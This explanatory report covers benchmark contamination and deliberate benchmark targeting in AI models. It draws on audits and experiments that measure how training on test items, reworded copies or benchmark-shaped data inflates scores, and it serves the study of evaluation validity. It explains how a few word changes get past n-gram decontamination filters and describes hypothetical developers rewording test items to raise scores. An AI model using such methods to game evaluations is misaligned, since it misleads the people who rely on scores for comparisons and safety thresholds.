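# Deliberate benchmark targeting, incidental contamination and legitimate skill training in AI models

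## What a benchmark score claims and how training can make it misleading

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to compare models, and laboratories consult them when judging whether a system is safe to release. A score can rise because the model became better at the skill being tested, or because its training data included the test's own questions, reworded copies of them, or thousands of new questions written to resemble them. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or equivalent copies, in a model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. *Deliberate benchmark targeting* is choosing training data, practice environments or checkpoints (saved versions of a model) to raise the score on a particular benchmark,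 which a developer can do without training on any of the benchmark's items.

### Items, graders and training data

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. A benchmark item is one such question with its answer. A grader is the procedure that marks the response, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that one task can have several graders.

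Some graders are more complex than an answer key. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 500 items, each made from a real bug report and the software project as it stood before the repair. The model writes a change to the code without seeing the tests that will judge it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that nothing else broke. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some tests require details missing from the bug report, so a model that saw the original repair during training has information that other models lack.

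The standard defence against this in machine learning is to separate training data from test data. A researcher trains the model on one part of the data and measures its performance on the rest, which it never saw. With language models, no one person controls both parts, because developers gather training text from much of the web and benchmark writers publish their tests there. Some evaluators now try to restore the split by withholding the test. In July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards agency NIST announced a programme that scores models on datasets their developers cannot access.

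A model learns from data in stages. In pretraining, the largest stage, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. Mid-training continues this on a smaller and richer selection of text, often heavy in mathematics and code. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever a grader rewards. A task with an automatic grader used this way is called an RL environment. A benchmark item already has a question and a grader, so it can become an RL environment with very little change.

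Test material can enter the training data at any of these stages. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They examined a 1% sample of the pretraining and mid-training text and all of the later data. Every dataset contained equivalents of items from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. Olmo's developers had already run a filter to remove documents that share runs of words with test items.

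### Four inferences from one number

When a model answers 430 of 500 benchmark questions correctly, few readers care about those particular questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, separates two inferences that readers make from such a result. The first is to more questions of the same kind, and the second is from there to a hidden property such as reasoning ability. NIST's *New Report* (2026) describes the first statistically, as an inference from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, to generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. More questions and better statistics reduce the error in the first inference but don't support the second. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark whose author copied the questions from a tutorial site. Models that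 trained on the site score highest, and the conclusion that they can code is wrong even though the scores are stable from run to run and pass every internal check.

The fault there lies in the interpretation. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) distinguishes a test score from the inference drawn from it. At least four inferences are common, and the same training can invalidate one inference but not another. Suppose model A would solve 60% of new school word problems and model B 70%.

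The simplest conclusion a reader can draw from a benchmark score is that the model can solve about that share of similar problems. If contamination adds ten points to the scores of two models, the reader will overestimate the skill level of both.

A ranking can be correct even when the scores are inflated. If A would score 60 and B 70 without inflation, adding ten points to each keeps B ahead, but adding fifteen to A alone puts the weaker model in front, 75 to 70. Rankings can also mislead without contamination. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

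Readers also infer a trend from the scores of successive models. Constant inflation doesn't affect that trend, but inflation that grows with each generation looks like progress. OpenAI came to suspect growing inflation in SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and stopped reporting the benchmark because improvements increasingly reflected exposure during training. SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it recommended, had a different problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public items. Together, these figures imply that the leading model passed some of the broken tasks.

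The fourth inference is that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) called the ability to complete software tasks autonomously a key component of the "Medium" level in one of the company's risk categories. Whether spurious points affect this inference depends on how close the model is to the threshold. If the threshold is 75%, ten spurious points lift model B above it, while model A reaches only 70% and stays below.

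Saying that training "corrupts measurement" makes sense only if we state what we are inferring from the score. Training corrupts the measurement when it changes the score without a corresponding change in the thing we are inferring.

### One word problem at six distances

A hypothetical benchmark of school word problems includes this item: "A ferry makes 6 crossings a day and carries 45 passengers on each. On Tuesday it cancels 2 crossings. How many passengers does it carry on Tuesday?" The answer is 180, and the grader accepts a response only if its last line contains that number and nothing else. Training can expose a model to this problem or to related material in six ways.

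1. The item verbatim. The training data contain the ferry problem word for word, with or without the answer.
2. The item reworded or translated. "Tuesday's timetable had six sailings, but two never left. Each of the others took 45 people across. How many people crossed?" A Portuguese version would do as well. Such a copy is a *semantic duplicate*: the wording differs, but learning to solve it suffices to solve the original.
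3. A new problem from the same template. The ferry now makes 9 crossings with 32 passengers on each, and cancels 3. The answer is 192, so remembering 180 is useless, but the method is identical.
4. A new problem in the benchmark's format. "A school buys 8 boxes of chalk with 24 sticks in each. Its classes use 50 sticks a month. How many sticks remain after 2 months?" The length, difficulty and grading match the benchmark, and the solution (92) takes a different route. This is *benchmark-shaped data*.
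5. Practice in the answer format alone. The model learns to finish with a bare number on the last line, using questions such as how many legs a spider has. It does no arithmetic. Practice of this sort is one form of *training on the test task*, which means using knowledge of the evaluation task at training time without using its items.
6. General practice in arithmetic: multiplication drills, invoices, textbook chapters on rates, none of it in the benchmark's format.

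Some boundaries between the steps are unclear. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a semantic duplicate if it poses a more general task that the same method solves, and by that definition some step 3 problems belong in step 2. The six steps also don't form a single scale, because step 5 shares the test's format but none of its skill, while step 6 shares the skill but not the format. Format practice at step 5 can also make a score more accurate. If the model could always do the sum but used to be marked wrong for writing "180 passengers", the old score was too low and the new one is a better guide to its level, although the rise doesn't reflect any improvement in arithmetic.

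Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, built a similar ladder for competitive programming to measure how far learning generalizes. They trained a small Qwen model on 64 problems, then tested it on the same problems, the same problems in a different programming language, versions with a completely new story, other problems from the same algorithmic family, and unrelated problems. To compare training methods fairly, they chose checkpoints that solved about 70% of the original problems. At those checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning had gained 20 points in the new language and nothing under the new story, and had lost 6 points on other problems in the family. Reinforcement learning had gained 38, 14 and 8 points on the same three tests. How much a score changes therefore depends on the training method as well as on how close the training material is to the test item.

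### Three gains and what separates them

An evaluator who can test a model before and after some training can compare three gains: on the items it trained on, on unseen items of the same benchmark, and on a *control benchmark*, which is a different test of the same skill. A model of test scores in Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter helps to show what the comparison isolates. It writes a model's result on an item as a sum:

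result = λθ + γN + z

Here θ is the skill, and λ is how strongly the item depends on it. N is some irrelevant trait that helps on many items, such as ease with the answer format, and γ is its weight. The last term, z, is specific to one item. Memorising the ferry problem raises z for that problem, format practice raises N, and learning arithmetic raises θ.

All three terms, θ, N and z, can raise the score on trained items. For unseen items of the same benchmark, z has not changed, so only θ and N can raise the score. On a control benchmark with another format, only θ can. The gain on trained items minus the gain on unseen items therefore indicates memorisation, and the gain on unseen items minus the gain on the control indicates *benchmark-specific gain*. The gain on the control itself is *transfer*.

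A control can be trusted because two tests of the same skill should agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that a model above average on MATH should also be above average on FrontierMath if both measure mathematical skill. Education researchers compared tests this way in schools well before language models existed. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* began with the expectation that much of the good news from high-stakes tests would be illusory, because schools were giving too much attention to the specific content of those tests.

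*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports an experiment that rewrote an AI research assistant's instructions without training the model. The apparent gain on the validation questions was 0.202, compared with 0.079 on held-out questions about other topics. The winning instructions contained specific training questions and their answers.

Spiesberger and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles set in short stories. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the copied half and to 87.3% on the other half. On the control, a set of detective puzzles, it fell from 28.3% to 27.7%. By subtraction, memorisation accounts for less than a point and benchmark-specific gain for about 22. But guessing scores about 24% on the detective puzzles, and a test on which the model barely beats chance may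 not show a real improvement.

The second subtraction is only a guide, because points on different tests are not on the same scale. In the notation above, λ differs from test to test, so the same growth in skill raises the score more on one test than on another. In the MBPP results of the same experiment, training on reworded items raised accuracy on unseen items by 7.2 points and on the control, another set of Python exercises, by 11.7. Taken literally, the benchmark-specific gain was minus 4.5 points, which makes no sense as a quantity. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing each gain by the room left for improvement, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts as half of what was possible and a rise from 40% to 45% as a twelfth. This corrects for ceilings, but it doesn't make a point of headroom on an easy test equivalent to one on a hard test.

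The first subtraction also has a weakness, because the model may already have seen items that an experimenter labels unseen. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data already contained about half of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, before Spiesberger and colleagues began training on the benchmark. A safer comparison uses a *fresh paired set*, which consists of new items that evaluators write after the model's training has ended to match the benchmark in style and difficulty.

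### Intent and effect

We can't tell from any of these subtractions what the developer meant to do. Whether or not a developer set out to raise a score, the score may or may not still support the claim made from it. In the invented cases below, the claim is that a model has become better at arithmetic.

| | The score supports the claim | The score does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer meant to raise the score** | A team trails on the word-problem benchmark, finds that its model multiplies badly, and buys broad arithmetic practice. The model improves on this benchmark and on other arithmetic tests. | A team pays writers to reword the benchmark's items, the ferry problem included, and trains on the copies. The model does no better on fresh problems. |
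| **The developer did not mean to raise the score** | A team adds accounting textbooks to please business customers. Arithmetic improves on every test, and the benchmark score rises with it. | A web crawl picks up a teachers' forum that discusses the ferry problem and hundreds of other items, with answers. Nobody notices, and the model recites them. |

The bottom right cell probably contains many cases. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even where developers act in good faith, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the kind they studied was likely accidental. Accidental contamination makes a score just as misleading as deliberate contamination. Bean and colleagues also describe how scores can become misleading even when the data contains no test items and nobody is trying to game the benchmark. When a whole field keeps whichever techniques do best on a popular benchmark, the techniques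 gradually come to fit that benchmark.

Motive is just as poor a guide in the other direction. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* examined American state school tests that repeatedly tested the same few parts of the curriculum. Pupils did better on items from those parts, which suggests that teachers had focused their lessons there. The pupils may well have learned what the lessons covered, but an official who took their scores as a measure of the whole curriculum would have overestimated how much of it they knew.

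## Training on the test items themselves

Once a benchmark is public, people can copy its questions into lecture notes, forum threads and code repositories, often with the answers. A web crawl can then add those copies to training data without anyone choosing them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify GitHub repositories that store mathematics problems with their official solutions as a likely source of contamination in Qwen2.5, a family of openly released models.

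Some benchmark material was public before the benchmark existed. The repairs that serve as reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified belong to the public history of popular Python projects, and those projects' release notes describe them. Similarly, contestants in "capture the flag" computer-security contests, who break into a program to find a hidden string called the flag, often publish walkthroughs afterwards. *Reveree* (2026) describes testing for memorisation by giving a model the challenge's description without the program and asking for the flag. It is nearly impossible to work out a flag from the description, so an exact match is very strong evidence of memorisation. Claude Opus 4.7 produced exact matches for 7.4% of the flags in the picoCTF collection, but no model produced any for the NYU-CTF collection.

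Datasets compiled by others can also contain test items. If the compilers of a large collection of mathematics problems merged a benchmark's test split into its training split, or mislabelled one as the other, the test items will look like ordinary training problems to a team that downloads the collection. Even the smaller datasets that developers use late in training can contain test items. For example, Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data included exact ZebraLogic puzzles.

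### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task came from the web framework Django, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not specified in the bug report. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, the kind of detail found in release notes.

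OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the item's identifier, the bug report, the reference repair and the tests. Over 15 turns, it could vary its prompts and even supply the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated each answer by how much new, task-specific information it contained. Since GPT-5 had the solution, a second judge checked that its prompts had not revealed too much of it in the strongest cases, and staff read the examples that OpenAI published.

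Those examples vary in strength. Gemini 3 Flash received only an item's identifier and returned details of the bug report and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. That output is hard to explain without exposure to the item.

GPT-5.2 received an identifier and a fragment of the report about a missing username, and it produced the new condition from the repair, which also covers a missing password. OpenAI calls this the exact repair, but in the published transcript the model puts the condition earlier in the method than the original repair does, before the code that looks for the username in a second place. The password condition still suggests that the model had seen the repair, because the hint didn't mention a password.

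Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, along with the four lines beneath it. Those lines were in the public code until the original fix deleted them, so any model taking the test would see them. Opus had clearly memorised part of the project, but it is less clear from this example whether it had memorised the solution.

OpenAI separately examined whether the tests were fair. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 items that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 items. In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required one particular implementation. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name not in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the bug report had not described.

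A model's total score doesn't show whether faulty tests have lowered it or memorised repairs have raised it. Because the 82 faulty items make up about 16% of the benchmark, a model that hasn't memorised the repairs would be unlikely to score much above 84%. Gains beyond that point would be more likely to reflect memory than skill.

OpenAI published examples of the contamination but did not estimate how many points it added to scores. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an estimate. The researchers first revealed each bug report piece by piece to models that could not see the code, while human experts looked for specifics that the models had not yet been shown. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the items and recalled parts of the repair or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes weaker evidence, such as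 naming the file that needs changing, which someone who knows Django well might guess.

The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, changing the order of definitions and rewriting the code near the bug. They checked that the software still worked as before and still had the bug. The success rates of four models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower the success rate on issues newer than the models, so it does not seem to make the tasks harder in themselves. But renaming lowered success rates the most of the four changes, and it keeps a model from using its general familiarity with a project as well as any memory of a particular repair. Many users would count that familiarity as skill, just as an engineer who knows Django well is better at fixing it. The drop therefore can't all be attributed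 to memorised solutions.

### Copies, model size and forgetting

Researchers measure the effect of exposure directly by training models from scratch on data that includes a known number of copies of the test items. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice and similar benchmarks into ordinary web text and left out 10,000 others. The models had up to 1.6 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Each trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, the ratio the "Chinchilla" rule recommends for a fixed computing budget. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

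| Parameters | Questions never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

The paper gives the third dose as 36 copies in its text and 32 in its results. With 144 copies, the smallest model scores higher than the largest, although it is ten points worse on questions it has not seen, so the score at that dose is no use for judging which model is better. With four copies, the models stay in the same order, but the smallest gains about 6 points and the largest more than 15, so contamination exaggerates the benefit of size. Bigger models memorise more readily. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest and largest models on the same 7 billion tokens,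 four copies added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest's.

More training text shrinks the advantage because the model forgets the test questions. Twelve copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but no detectable advantage at fifteen times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early, between one and two times the Chinchilla amount. After five more Chinchilla amounts of clean text, the advantage had gone, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. The clean text had to be new, because when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the advantage had disappeared.

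Part of the mechanism is a routine setting called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate at a step and λ the strength of the decay, whatever the model learned at some earlier step survives n further steps with the weight

w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γₙλ)

For example, with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, w falls to about 5% after 100,000 steps. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a cautious estimate for training runs too large for them to repeat. It suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate is a heuristic, since an early example can still influence the path of later training.

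The researchers trained a partly trained version of OLMo-7B on four copies of each of four whole benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. No significant gain remained on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points remained on the other two.

Exposure before the end of training also matters. Questions spread evenly through training inflated the small models' scores the most, followed by those concentrated near the end, and then those seen mainly at the start. Spaced repetition seems to work on language models much as it does on students. It also explains why Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found that the effect of heavy contamination persisted through long training. They spread the copies across 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for their model.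 Four copies added about 1 point, and 144 copies added 19.

The number of copies of a test item in the training data is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same material into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each. The models trained on the larger corpus memorised the material less well.

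The effect of training on test items also depends on the form of the answer. In most of these tests, the model chooses between a few short options, so a slight preference for the right one is enough. To reproduce a memorised solution, a model must get every token right. If it has a 99% chance at each token, it completes a 15-token solution 86% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near the uncontaminated level, and at around 100 they jumped to the ceiling. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. They also fell sharply when the models sampled tokens more randomly, as one would expect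 if a single wrong token can disrupt the recitation.

In these experiments, a single exposure to test items had little or no detectable effect on scores, contrary to the common claim that any exposure spoils them. In preliminary runs, Bordt and colleagues saw differences of one or two points, within their margin of error. A 500-item test has a standard error of about two points when a model gets half the items right, so nobody would notice such an effect in one score, although it could decide a close ranking. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model trained on a single copy of the test items assigned higher probability to the text of the solutions but solved hardly any more problems.

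These results are only weakly reassuring, for two reasons. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the MATH models had at most 344 million, so the thresholds may not apply to commercial systems. A popular benchmark is also unlikely to appear only once in the training data. When Gemini 3 Flash can reconstruct a repair from its identifier, this is most likely because the web contains many copies of that repair, which appeared in its training data at intervals throughout training.

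### Leaked questions at the end of training

When a test item leaks into fine-tuning, there is almost no other data to dilute it and little further training to erase it. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) simulated such a leak using GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 questions. They first trained a clean version of each model on 1,840 general instructions and 660 questions from GSM8K's training split. Starting from that version, they trained a contaminated one for five passes on 660 questions from the test split and the same general instructions. The other 659 test questions appeared in no training data.

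Hou and colleagues sampled 50 answers to every test question and recorded the share that were correct. For Llama-2-7B, before any attempt to suppress the memorised answers, the average over all 1,319 questions rose by 32 percentage points, from about 22% to about 54%. They don't break this average down into leaked and unleaked questions. If accuracy on the unleaked half had not changed, accuracy on the leaked half would have risen from about 22% to about 87%. The true figure for the leaked half may be lower, because the contaminated model also had five more training passes on GSM8K-style problems, which could have improved its accuracy on the unleaked half.

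The variety of the answers does separate the two halves. On leaked questions the 50 answers mostly followed one path, close to the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, while on unleaked questions they varied widely. The inflation also occurred in Gemma-4-E2B and Pythia-12B. The researchers' preferred measure groups the questions by how often the clean model solves them, averages the size of the change within each group, then averages across groups. It was 0.33 for Llama-2, 0.31 for Gemma-4-E2B and 0.21 for Pythia-12B, on a scale where 0 means that contamination changed nothing.

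### Qwen2.5 and the reward that shouldn't have worked

Contamination can also mislead researchers who aren't trying to rate a model. In 2025 several groups were using Qwen2.5 to study reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Some reported that random rewards also raised the model's scores. Taken at face value, these results meant a model could improve at mathematics without any information about which of its answers were right.

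Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem benchmark. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

The researchers then repeated the reward experiment. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 but did little for Llama or made it worse. To rule out contamination, the researchers randomly generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these expressions, while random rewards produced no reliable gain.

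Wu and colleagues also suggest why random rewards could help a model recite memorised answers. The training method lets a word's probability move by at most 20% in either direction per update. A word with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes cancel out. For a word at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever takes effect, and it pushes the word's probability back up. Random rewards therefore strengthen the words the model already found highly probable, which on a contaminated benchmark include the memorised answers.

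Even comparing one model's scores before and after training is unreliable, because score inflation grows if the training makes memorised test answers easier to retrieve.

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500, but somewhat weaker evidence that memorisation explains the effect of random rewards. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the apparent gain to format, since the official chat template had lowered the base model's starting score. Also, unlike MATH-500, their uncontaminated test consists of bare arithmetic with long decimal answers, and it needed a reward that gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might instead bring out a habit that helps with competition problems but not with long arithmetic, such as reasoning in code, which is how Shao and colleagues had explained the effect. Repeating the experiment on competition problems written after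 the model's release would better distinguish the two explanations.

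## Training on reworded or translated test items

To remove verbatim copies of test items, most developers search their training data for runs of words that also occur in a benchmark and delete the documents that match. This is called *n-gram decontamination*. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues found that the standard filters didn't catch reworded test items, and that training on them raised models' scores on the originals.

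### An n-gram filter applied to the ferry problem

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, where n is often 13. The filter works in five steps.

1. Normalise. The program converts all text to lower case and strips the punctuation.
2. Tokenise. It splits the text into words or tokens. The ferry problem ("A ferry makes 6 crossings a day and carries 45 passengers on each. On Tuesday it cancels 2 crossings. How many passengers does it carry on Tuesday?") becomes 27 words.
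3. Index. It stores every 13-word run in every benchmark item. The ferry problem has 27 − 13 + 1 = 15 of them, and the first is the whole opening sentence.
4. Match. It moves a 13-word window through each training document, one word at a time, and looks up each window in the index.
5. Threshold. It removes the document if enough windows match. In *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which describes a project to generate synthetic textbooks, one match is enough.

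Suppose a training document contains this version: "A ferry makes 6 crossings a day and takes 45 passengers on each. On Tuesday it cancels 2 trips. How many passengers does it carry on Tuesday?" Only two words have changed, but the longest run it shares with the original is nine words ("45 passengers on each on tuesday it cancels 2"), so no 13-word window matches and the filter keeps the document. The number of well-placed changes needed to get past the filter is the item's length in words divided by the window length n, rounded down. The ferry problem needs two changes when n is 13 and three when n is 8. A smaller n catches more copies, but it also flags unrelated documents that share a stock phrase.

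The filter also can't distinguish a reworded item from a new one. If someone keeps every word of the ferry problem and changes only its three numbers, the longest shared run is again nine words. A Portuguese version shares little except the numerals. A filter that indexes only the question would miss even verbatim copies of very short items. The MBPP exercise "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere", for example, has ten words, so it contains no 13-word run.

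A clean result from such a filter therefore rules out very little. *Tmax* (2026), which presents a recipe for training agents to use a computer's command line, reports 0% overlap between its training tasks and two command-line benchmarks, using 13-token windows. This is good evidence that nobody pasted in the task descriptions, but no evidence about whether the training tasks include reworded versions of them.

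### Searching Olmo 3's data by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for the copies that such filters leave behind. Their definition of a semantic duplicate is functional: learning to solve the training example must suffice to solve the test item. To find candidates they used an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

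cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The researchers embedded around 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text. For each item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they took the most similar 0.1% of texts in each training dataset. They then examined either the closest 100 of these or a random 100. They used Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each text duplicated the item, and Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs that Flash had flagged.

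The second stage was necessary because similar embeddings suggest duplication but do not establish it. Between 15% and 40% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were not duplicates, and some true duplicates scored much lower.

To measure the judge's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini 3 Flash identified at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts described the same task. When the training example described a more general task that included the test item, the model missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted as duplicates at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category that the researchers considered non-duplicates.

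Every MBPP item and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate among their closest matches. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. MuSR, which consists of murder mysteries and other story puzzles, had none. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judge missed more duplicates than it falsely identified and they searched only 1% of the pretraining text. But an item counts as contaminated if even one of its hundred or more candidates is judged a duplicate, so even a low error rate per candidate can wrongly mark many items as contaminated. The first judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated pairs in the hand-labelled MBPP set as duplicates. At that rate, a batch of 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99% chance of containing at least one false duplicate.

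The recheck by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed many of these errors. The MBPP result is also too strong to depend on them, because about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates and the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of items. The CodeForces figure is less certain because only 28.4% of its problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the share with any duplicate rose towards 76% as the researchers checked more candidates.

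Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles, and of 70% or more of those with grids of 4 × 4 or larger. Olmo's developers have since fixed this. According to their figures, the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement-learning stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this rise. They may be right, but the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, whose data contained no ZebraLogic duplicates, so the further 4.5 points could also be ordinary improvement.

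The researchers then ran the duplicate pairs they had confirmed through developers' published filters and some standard alternatives. The table shows the percentage of pairs each one removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 (shared strings of 50 characters) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83 | 0.10 |
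| MinHash (overall word overlap) with 13-grams | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21 |
| Code embeddings | not run | 0.20 |
| All combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the n-gram methods, because Olmo's developers had already run an n-gram filter on the data, so copies that are easy for these methods to catch were more likely to be gone before the search began. The table therefore shows how little a second pass would add, rather than what share of all leaked items these filters stop.

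### What reworded copies do to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on generated duplicates of half the items in MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark. For MuSR they used only the murder mysteries, where the task is to decide which of two suspects is guilty. Each mystery comes from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity, so the researchers could write a new story from the same tree or first change the facts about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP they reworded the exercises and wrote alternative solutions in Python.

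The table applies the subtractions from the first section. The first three columns of figures are gains in percentage points over the model before fine-tuning. Seen minus unseen indicates memorisation, and unseen minus control indicates benchmark-specific gain.

| Training data | Seen items | Unseen items | Control | Seen − unseen | Unseen − control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, same facts in a new story | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 19.2 |
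| MuSR, innocent suspect's facts changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 | −0.4 | 20.4 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded, shuffled and swapped | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −8.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 | 1.5 | −4.5 |

The MuSR rows show what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization, a gain that extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to other tests of the skill. As with training on exact copies, the model improved as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones. The evidence that the gain did not extend to other tests is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control.

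Part of the MuSR gain probably came from the written solutions used in training. Olmo 3 Instruct doesn't normally write out long reasoning, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on these mysteries, write a reasoned solution to each training item. After three passes through the data, Olmo scored between 86% and 87%. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84%, wrote the solutions instead, Olmo scored between 81% and 83%. Olmo did better with the stronger model's solutions, as we would expect if it was learning how the model that wrote them weighs one suspect against another.

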